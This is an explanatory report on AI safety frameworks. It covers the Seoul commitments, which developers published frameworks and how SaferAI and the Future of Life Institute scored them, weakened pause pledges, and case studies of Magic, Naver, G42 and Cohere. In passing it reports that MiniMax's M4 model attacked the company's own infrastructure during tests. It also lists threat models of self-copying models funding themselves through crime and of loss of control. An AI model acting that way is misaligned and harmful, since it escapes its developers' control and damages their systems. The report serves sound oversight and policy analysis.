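# Helping AI developers that do not yet have a frontier model or a safety framework

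## Safety frameworks and the firms that lack them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most capable ones in existence. Since 2023, several of the companies that train such models have published safety frameworks, sometimes called frontier safety policies, which are written plans for identifying, testing for and limiting the severe risks that their strongest models might pose. There is no agreed threshold for "severe", but *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks draft from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, suggests thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

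METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most developers of general-purpose models had not. Many of these are pre-frontier developers, meaning firms whose models are still clearly less capable than the best. These firms vary in size and wealth. Others are new laboratories that have released little or nothing. A few publicly promised a framework and missed the date.

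### What goes into a framework

Imagine a company that trains a chatbot, and whose staff worry that the next version might help a novice make a biological weapon.

Developers start a safety framework with threat modelling, which means working out in detail how a model could contribute to harm. For bioweapons, for example, staff work with biologists to identify where a novice would get stuck and whether a chatbot could help them past the obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body of large developers, puts this step first and says every framework should cover two areas, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many published frameworks add a third, AI that speeds up AI research.

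Next the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain such a weapon and use it. OpenAI adds a baseline by requiring that the help go meaningfully beyond what the same novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Without some baseline, the help a textbook gives would also count. The company sets the threshold early because later it will have a finished model, a launch date and a lot of money tied up in both. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting promise an "if-then commitment", meaning that if the model can do a certain thing, the developer will respond in a certain way. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that ability is only a proxy for risk. A developer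 could instead base its threshold on the likelihood or severity of the harm.

The next step is to test the model with dangerous-capability evaluations. A cheap one is a multiple-choice exam. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols that METR uses as an example, human experts score 79%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 57.4%, and its successor o1-preview scored 73.1%. Both scores use the model's consensus answer over 32 attempts. A more expensive test gives untrained volunteers harmless tasks that require the same skills as weapon-making, and compares how well they do with and without the chatbot.

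A low score proves little unless the testers tried hard to draw out what the model can do. This work, called elicitation, takes skill and includes retraining the model so that it stops refusing, giving it tools and rewriting the instructions. Testers also need to repeat the evaluation because developers keep improving models after the main training run. Under METR's draft, a firm that has reached the frontier must repeat its full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a new model has used four times the effective computing power of the last one tested.

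If the chatbot crosses the line, the company needs two kinds of safeguards. Some control how the model is used, by having it refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting riskier functions to verified customers. The others protect the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter. RAND, an American research institute, grades this protection from security level 1 (SL1), which stops amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the top operations of leading states. For a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons, METR's draft suggests security good enough to stop most criminal groups and insiders, roughly SL3.

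All of this works differently for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove its safeguards far more easily and that the developer can never recall it. A firm that publishes its weights therefore has to rely almost entirely on testing the model before release.

Once safeguards are in place, the company weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to release the chatbot, hold it back or stop training. Some developers set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers can already produce rudimentary safety cases from existing frameworks, but safety cases for future systems will probably require research breakthroughs.

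A framework must also assign responsibility for carrying it out. METR's draft includes a named person responsible for the tests, a committee that approves changes, an outside auditor and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Finally, the company publishes the framework and reports on how it is carrying it out, omitting anything that would help an attacker. Publication lets outsiders hold the company to its commitments, which some firms may find the least attractive part.

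### The promise made at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies. The other thirteen organisations had promised to produce one by the next summit,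 less than nine months away, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025).

The commitments are voluntary. Their eight paragraphs follow the steps above fairly closely, from assessing risks to explaining the role of outsiders. Signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The commitments cover only those models. Yet every signatory undertook to publish a framework, including several whose models were not generally considered to be at the frontier. Read literally, these firms promised a plan for models they did not have. A firm behind the frontier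 could reasonably treat the definition as a reason either to prepare or to do nothing.

More companies joined the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and METR counts four additions in all. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made similar pledges through their own industry alliance.

### A question without a published answer

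Between the two summits, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) held a conference to help signatories write their frameworks. It ran the event with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, on 21 and 22 November 2024 in the San Francisco Bay Area. AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) reprints the call for submissions, which lists twelve topics. Most concern how to design a framework, including its evaluations, thresholds, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny. The fourth is about companies "yet to produce a frontier AI system and/or a safety framework". AISI asked what challenges these companies share, what resources would help them, and how governments, academia, other companies and civil society could support them better.

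Most of the people best placed to answer were not at the conference. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, describes a closed event held primarily for signatories, with room for about 90 people. The organisers chose the other guests for their record of research on the listed topics. Most of these guests came from universities, think tanks, public bodies and testing organisations, and a few came from organisations that also train models, such as Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. A start-up that was not a signatory had no obvious way to attend. Some signatories could still speak from experience of lacking a framework, since only a handful of firms had published one by then.

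GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the conference had 100 participants and presentations on 51 accepted papers. It mentions "several areas of consensus" but does not name them. AISI had announced that it intended to publish lightly edited proceedings with most of the submissions, but they seem never to have appeared. AISI's list of organisational posts, which runs to December 2025, includes the call for submissions but no later post about the conference, and GovAI's account does not mention a volume. It is therefore unknown whether any of the 51 papers addressed the question about firms without a framework.

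Two public documents from the same months are close to it. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published five days before the Paris summit opened, is a general guide that summarises current thinking on how to write an effective framework. METR's draft is much closer, because METR wrote it for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and it starts with tests that need few resources. METR was invited to the conference, so a connection is possible. But the draft cites a paper from December 2024, so the version now online cannot be exactly what anyone presented in November.

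### Three different kinds of firm

The "and/or" in AISI's question joins companies that have little in common beyond a missing document.

Some developers without a safety framework have little money. A start-up with ten employees and a modest model is unlikely to have a biologist who can write test questions or a security team to protect the model's weights. EU law calls smaller companies small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and the next size up small mid-caps (SMCs). Small firms may still be interested in safety. Bengio and colleagues list little-known names such as Accexible, Lawise and Open Hippo beside Amazon and Google among the more than two dozen signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Free tests, a ready-made template and access to somebody else's evaluators could plausibly determine whether a firm of this size adopts a safety framework.

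Other firms have plenty of money but no frontier model yet. These include new laboratories that raise large sums before they release anything, and state-backed bodies such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which signed at Seoul and in the same announcement restated its commitment to releasing its language models openly. A grant would be wasted on these firms because they are shorter of time than of money. One large training run can bring a well-funded laboratory from far behind to near the frontier. It will then need thresholds, testers and secure computers all at once, none of which it can put in place within a week, so help has to come early. That help might be experienced people, or a safety plan that starts with light requirements and tightens automatically when the laboratory's models reach a set score.

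Some large, established companies have published something other than a frontier safety framework, or nothing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from early 2025, notes that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Both companies can afford lawyers, security staff and consultants. They may have concluded that their models fall outside the Seoul definition, or they may prefer not to make promises others can check; an outsider cannot tell which. In either case, a free template would not change what they do, but a clearer rule about which models are covered might, as might pressure from customers, investors or the law.

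Mixing up these firms leads to bad policy. A government that assumes every firm without a frontier model is poor will subsidise companies that don't need the money. It will also excuse a laboratory with few staff, no sales and billions in the bank if it assumes that small firms are harmless.

Legislators have met the same problem, and they usually approximate the frontier by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is a "model with systemic risk", its class for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds a revenue test. A developer above the threshold must publish a framework only if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Revenue is an odd measure of a young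 laboratory's wealth, because a laboratory funded by investors can train a model above the compute threshold and still earn too little to count as "large".

There is little direct research on how to help any of these firms. Studies that grade frameworks, such as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), can only grade companies that have written one, and METR says on its *Published company policies* page that its drafts are illustrative and not recommendations. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of the published frameworks and their scores, reports on the few firms that wrote a framework while behind the frontier, companies' own statements and the costs they face, template designs, tests of weaker models, laws, support programmes, and studies of safety advice to small firms in other industries.

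## Who has published a framework, and how the documents score

Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and by early 2025 twelve of them had published a safety framework. METR listed the twelve at the time as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic, an American start-up working on AI programmers. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had not published one. The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, had substitutes for a framework.

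Almost two years later, no signatory beyond the twelve is known to have published a framework. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR's list already included all twelve early that year, so the firms that published in 2025 must have done so close to the Paris deadline. The deadline seems to have prompted them to publish, but it has had no visible effect on the eight signatories that missed it.

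### The eight that missed the deadline

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) or Mistral in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

Mistral may have given the EU's AI Office a framework that the public cannot read. The European Commission (2025) lists the company as a signatory of the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to submit a framework to the office.

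01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute had still not published a framework at the most recent count, which is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, with notes that mention events of February 2026). Inflection AI is a borderline case because *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites a company document called "Our policy on frontier safety", which METR does not count as a framework.

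IBM and Samsung are easy to overlook when counting the signatories that broke the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the total as eight, which is right only if the two companies' substitutes for a framework do not count. Other authors mention only the other six signatories.

### Developers that never signed

Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, though both signed the Chinese industry pledges of December 2024. Alibaba had no framework of its own when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026.

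Neither did DeepSeek, but that has changed. On 3 December 2026 the company put a summary of a risk policy on its website. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the details. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it will test each model without the filters that protect its own online service. It then sorts the model into one of three tiers in each area of risk:

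- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights once the model passes its safety tests.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. It needs further analysis, safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee of at least seven people.
- **L3:** the model matches or beats the best models of any kind. DeepSeek will release the weights only if its analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety, which it records internally.

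This document has most of the parts of a safety framework, including a condition for withholding a model. But an outsider cannot check the margin of safety, and the tiers depend entirely on what other companies have released, so a model that counts as L3 today could be L1 in a year without becoming any less dangerous.

Some well-funded laboratories were founded too late to sign at Seoul or have stayed outside the commitments. They include Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati; and Reflection AI, an American company that plans open-weight models. In December 2025, METR and SaferAI, the research non-profit behind the December study, counted twelve firms with a framework, and none of these three was among them. None is known to have published one since, but nobody seems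 to have checked systematically. The Future of Life Institute does not grade them.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve documents

For its December 2025 study, SaferAI drew up 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring, two others reviewed it, and SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

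Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI deliberately set a standard that no AI company has reached, so a score of 34% does not mean a company is a third of the way to safety. A more useful comparison is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

Most of the firms behind the frontier did badly. Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%, the three lowest results. The exception is G42, from Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. But SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, according to a footnote in the study. G42 may have scored well because expert help produces better frameworks, or because the checklist's owners helped to draft the document, and one case is not enough to tell which.

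Governance was the strongest area for both G42, whose 38% was second only to Anthropic's 49%, and Naver, which scored 18%. A firm can settle governance questions without a biologist or a large model, and it has more good examples to borrow from than in any other area. Copying the best existing commitments would give a firm 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%.

Copying existing frameworks helps much less with risk analysis, where the best commitments combined score only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. None scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk not already on its list. A newcomer that copies the leading frameworks will have the same gaps.

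### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute gave the reviewers evidence on each company, mostly from public sources. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each area they knew well, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

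| Developer | Overall score for its framework, SaferAI, 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded |
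| Naver | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | not graded |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | no framework at the time | F |
| Mistral | no framework | F |

The institute told the last four companies in the table to publish a full safety framework. DeepSeek has since made some progress towards that, so its F is out of date.

Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework but each received a D-, because reviewers gave them some credit for dedicated safety teams and for signing industry commitments. xAI has a framework and received a D. Reviewers complained that xAI had not named anyone to make the decisions, which left its thresholds "effectively non-binding". On this scale, a weak framework earned a third of a letter grade more than no framework. A company that cares mainly about its grade therefore has little reason to publish a framework unless it is a good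 one.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both sets of results. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Meta and Google DeepMind swap places between the two columns. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta's framework had more explicit commitments.

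Another reason for caution is that some of what looks like poor safety may be poor disclosure. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the three with failing overall grades (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries.

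Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers, whose customers can build in their own controls. This is a fair complaint about grades that depend on filters and monitoring, but a poor defence against a low grade for safety frameworks. A company that gives away its weights can still write down what it will test before a release and what result would stop it, as DeepSeek has now done.

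For firms behind the frontier, the larger problem is that the index leaves out Magic, Naver, Cohere and G42, the smaller developers that wrote a framework. Nobody has graded their documents since SaferAI did in 2025.

### Weaker promises to stop

The strongest commitment in the early frameworks was to pause if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers found that Anthropic had replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backslid.

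SaferAI had already noticed a similar drift in 2025. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. SaferAI's general complaint is that companies rarely publish a log of changes with reasons, so outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Some revisions surely are corrections, since the first frameworks were based on guesses about models that did not exist yet.

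This matters a good deal to a firm writing its first framework, which is likely to start from a leader's latest version. A clause that makes pausing depend on competitors has a different effect for a firm that is behind. Suppose a laboratory two years behind the frontier promises to pause only if no rival has released a model as capable as its own. Several rivals already have, so the promise does not require the laboratory to pause, even on the day it is made.

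A reasonable argument for such clauses, and the one behind DeepSeek's L1 tier, is that withholding a weaker model protects hardly anybody if anyone can already download a stronger one. But that is true only if the stronger model was safe to release, or at least if the damage is already done. If each developer takes its limit from the others, one careless release loosens the limit for all of them. SaferAI warned of this in its study, and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found the same kind of exception among "all the developers".

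A newcomer can avoid the problem by copying selectively. METR keeps earlier versions of Anthropic's framework online, back to the first from September 2023, alongside the five it has listed in 2026 (3.0 to 3.4). A firm could take governance rules from a recent document and a promise to pause from an old one. It could also base its thresholds on what a model can do, regardless of what other developers have released.

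The leaders have sometimes paused or delayed training despite the weaker wording. Liu reports that in late 2026 OpenAI said it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Both companies kept the freedom to decide whether to pause, and a firm that copies their documents gets the same freedom but may not pause in practice.

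### What companies do without a document, and with one

Several firms with no published framework have recently taken precautions that a framework would require. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news summary, quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for a delay. The summary also reports that Z.ai had built systems to screen risky requests.

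MiniMax went further with M4, its new flagship model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that M4 broke published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure in the company's tests. MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version and is offering them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

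Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and said it would release the weights at the end of the month. Until then, it would let cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities attack the model with some of its restrictions removed. Mistral says the model ranks among the top five on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. In the announcement, it presents this ranking as a selling point and describes other companies' refusals as an obstacle to defenders. The announcement does not specify what the outside testers would have to find for Mistral to withhold the weights.

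That omission shows fairly well what a company loses without a framework. All three firms did some testing, and two of them changed a release because of what they knew or feared. But they decided case by case, so outsiders cannot predict what they will do next time or tell whether they have relaxed their standards.

Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but SaferAI found that it released Grok 4 without the usual report. Almost every framework requires some form of security for model weights, which is especially hard to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies did worse on protecting their weights than on any of their other earlier voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade weight security because companies disclose so little about it.

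A company's grade also does not show its reasons. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F for safety frameworks in July 2026. By December, DeepSeek had published a policy. Mistral is not known to have published one, and in September its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed the American debate about AI safety as a cover for rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

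## Firms behind the frontier that wrote a framework

Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere each published a safety framework while their models were still behind the frontier. They made different decisions about how much to prepare for dangers that their models probably could not cause yet. METR quotes all four documents in its comparison of frameworks. The table lists the risks that each firm covered in its first version and the people it put in charge.

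| Firm | Main risks covered | Who oversees the work |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and pay their own way through crime, possibly biological weapons | Leadership team and board of directors |
| Naver | Loss of control over AI, misuse (for example for biochemical weapons) | Board or its risk management committee |
| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | A governance board of four senior staff |
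| Cohere | Malicious use (malware, child sexual abuse material), harmful outputs (discrimination, insecure code) | Chief scientist |

### Magic put off the hard parts until a test score

Magic is a very small company that trains models that write software. Built In's company profile, *Magic (magic.dev)*, lists 47 employees and a founding year of 2022. In its framework, the AGI Readiness Policy, Magic mostly promises to write a fuller one later.

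The promise applies once a trained model is found to "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", a public set of programming-contest problems. Magic must then add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the evaluations aren't ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are. Magic also set a threshold on a private coding benchmark and promised to test for dangerous capabilities before releasing any model that beats the best existing ones at coding.

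The arrangement is sensible for a firm of this size. A coding company would run LiveCodeBench anyway, so monitoring the trigger takes almost no extra work. Coding skill is also clearly relevant to cyberattacks and automated AI research. It is a much worse indicator of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, though Magic listed those only as a potential concern.

Magic wrote down some dangerous abilities in advance, and they are more concrete than most, although it called them illustrative. As METR quotes the policy, one is the ability to cut an expert attacker's costs to a tenth when looking for unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Another is the ability to give a talented but malicious computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure with three months and a million dollars of computing.

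The safeguards are less detailed. Magic would train its models to refuse harmful requests and might filter their outputs. It would tighten the security of its weights "if and when" it saw evidence that a model was proficient in one of the listed dangerous capabilities. This is the weakest part of the policy, because the model would already exist by then and good security takes a long time to build.

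Engineers must tell the leadership and the board as soon as a model passes the threshold, and a staff member reports the current scores to the board every quarter. The board can raise the threshold, with input from outside security and safety advisers, if public evidence shows that models above it are harmless. Magic did not name the advisers in that clause.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) is relevant to whether a model has passed the threshold. It reported in September 2026 that the company had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. (A base model has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.) Magic then spent about 4 million dollars training a model with ten times more computing, which clearly beat every open base model on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts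 text.

Nobody can convert perplexity into a LiveCodeBench score, but it would be surprising if a finished coding model built on that base scored below 50%. Magic is not known to have published a score, or the evaluations that a score above 50% would require. In December 2025, METR's comparison still quoted the original promise. Magic may have done the evaluations privately or missed its own deadline, and outsiders cannot tell which. A promise to publish the score after each training run would have prevented this uncertainty with almost no extra work.

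### Naver dropped its testing schedule

Naver, which DT Next describes as South Korea's biggest internet portal operator, is much larger than Magic. In the Korean text of its first framework, Naver says it was the third in the world to build a very large language model centred on its own country's language. It had money and a board risk committee long before it had a safety framework.

That first framework, from 2024, dealt with two dangers, misuse and what Naver's press release called "severe disempowerment of the human species". For disempowerment, Naver (2024) said it would evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner "when performance is seen to have increased six times", and suggested the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. It left the schedule for more powerful future systems to be settled later. For misuse, it said it would look at a system's purpose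 and how much it needed safety guardrails, and deploy the system only if the guardrails had proved effective.

Naver's schedule has one advantage over Magic's trigger because it requires tests even if no model has done anything remarkable. But Naver did not specify what test result would require it to act. METR counts it, with Cohere and Nvidia, among the three companies whose frameworks contain no capability thresholds.

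In July 2026 Naver replaced the document with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which is about services such as search, shopping and AI agents. Naver now sorts possible harms by who suffers them (users, other members of society or the wider "AI service ecosystem") and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). The new framework has no category for loss of control, quarterly tests or sixfold rule.

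Naver then decides how closely to check a service based on its area of use and its reach. It is strictest with services that could seriously affect people and are in areas that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes as high-impact. It assesses these services before launch and keeps evaluating them afterwards. A service with a narrow use and little effect on anyone can launch with basic safety measures, and Naver will fix problems as they appear.

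Naver says it made the change because it now builds services from several models, some of them from other companies. This is a fair reason, since a shopping agent can go wrong even if every model in it has passed a test. But Naver still develops its own models, and it no longer commits to testing whether they could help someone build a weapon. The new procedure doesn't require anyone to look for this risk, although it would fit under "life and physical safety". Naver also doesn't name a result that would stop a launch.

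Meanwhile, Naver's governance has become stronger. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center with its own staff, which sits between the teams that run services and the board. The board still has the final say. Naver also names outside partners, including South Korea's AI Safety Institute, the country's Telecommunications Technology Association and an AI policy group at Seoul National University. A reader who checked only for a safety team and a responsible board would conclude that Naver had improved, and would miss that it had dropped the severe risks from its framework.

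The old schedule was in place for about two years. If Naver counted any of its models as frontier systems, that was long enough for roughly eight rounds of quarterly tests. No results from such tests are publicly known. Naver says it shares its safety work through publications such as an AI Safety Progress Report.

### G42 borrowed from larger companies

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, published its framework in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit. On its website, G42 credits METR and SaferAI as collaborators, and the result resembles a leading laboratory's framework, with similar thresholds and escalating levels of safeguards. Its biological threshold, for instance, is very close to Anthropic's. A model crosses it if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon.

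G42 differs from the leaders in how it checks whether a model has crossed a threshold. Full dangerous-capability evaluations are expensive, so it starts with public and in-house benchmarks. If another organisation has tested a model and found it "definitively below the capability threshold", and G42's model does worse than that model on the relevant open benchmarks, G42 will presume that its own model is below the threshold too. It has to run the full evaluations only if the first tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

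This comparison saves a great deal of work. It is also safer than DeepSeek's comparison with the strongest models available, because G42 may compare only with a model that somebody has tested and found to be below the threshold. A careless release by a competitor therefore does not loosen G42's limit.

The shortcut could fail if others don't publish trustworthy results for models somewhat stronger than G42's, or if G42's tests don't bring out its own model's full capabilities. G42 did promise to use elicitation in its evaluations. It also said it might test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, a step that an English-language template could easily omit.

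The framework has four levels of safeguards for deployed products and four for security. At the first level, a model needs no new safeguards, and G42 might release its weights. METR quotes the framework as saying that at the second level, even a determined user should not be able to get reliable weapons advice by tricking the model, and state-sponsored groups and organised criminals should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the deployment level the model needs, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security level.

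G42 also postponed some of the work. It wrote only a first set of thresholds, and when a model reaches one, G42 must define the next. It mentioned autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions.

G42's governance board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) identifies the chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, as the board's leader. The company's executive leadership committee approves changes to the framework.

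G42 gave itself six months to set up governance and basic security, and a year to expand monitoring and test its models with simulated attacks. Both deadlines passed long ago. In its press release, G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report, and on its website it said the report would be annual. The first report should have appeared by now, but G42 is not known to have published one. It is also not known to have revised the framework or announced that a model reached a threshold.

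G42 launched an open platform called the X-Risks Leaderboard, which measures the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to Fast Company Middle East. This is the closest any of the four firms has come to publishing test results on severe risks. But a leaderboard only compares models. To show that it was following its framework, G42 would have to publish which of its own models it had assessed and what it decided about each.

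### Cohere chose ordinary business risks

Cohere, a Toronto company, sells language models to other businesses. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a guide for buyers, estimates that Cohere has between 201 and 1,000 staff and 970 million dollars in funding. Cohere (2025) published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February, the last day of the Paris summit, and thanked researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing it.

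Cohere has no trigger for heavier duties because it rejected the idea behind such triggers, arguing that research on catastrophic risks was immature. It said that studies of biological weapons, for example, covered access to information but not the other steps an attacker needs, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere said it would concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

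Cohere's framework focuses on the sort of harm that worries a bank or a hospital. Its example of a likely and serious harm is a model summarising job applications in a discriminatory way. Cohere rates malware as potentially very severe but unlikely, because employers usually control what their staff do with company software. Its safeguards include access controls, tests in which outsiders try to break into its systems, and adjustable limits on what a model will write. Some customers run the models on their own computers, where Cohere cannot see the data, so it relies on them to do the monitoring.

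The complaint about the research had some merit in early 2025, but it is a poor reason to skip testing instead of improving the tests. OpenAI had tested its deep research models before adding safeguards and found them "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, according to its assessment as quoted by METR. A company that doubts such findings could still run a cheap open benchmark, as G42 does at its first step.

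Cohere's test for launching a model is also weaker than it sounds. Cohere considers a new model acceptable if evaluations show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. This catches a model that behaves worse than its predecessor, but not one that has become more capable of causing harm. For example, if one version refuses 95% of requests for malware and the next also refuses 95% but writes far better malware when it complies, the score has not fallen and Cohere can launch the new version, even though each failure now does more damage.

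Cohere's low estimate for malware also depended on businesses controlling access. By June 2026 Cohere was advertising Command A+ on its website as its most powerful model yet and "available open-source". An employer's rules don't restrict outsiders who can download the model themselves. Cohere wrote in the framework that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, so by its own reasoning an open release needs a new assessment.

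Cohere said it would update the framework, but it is not known to have published a second version or an evaluation of severe risks. It promised to publish results on ordinary harms, such as a standard benchmark for bias. In May 2026 Cohere announced that it had obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, a demanding security approval for selling cloud services to the American government. It used a platform run by another company, Second Front, so it did not have to build everything itself. Cohere can evidently meet a strict outside standard when customers insist on one.

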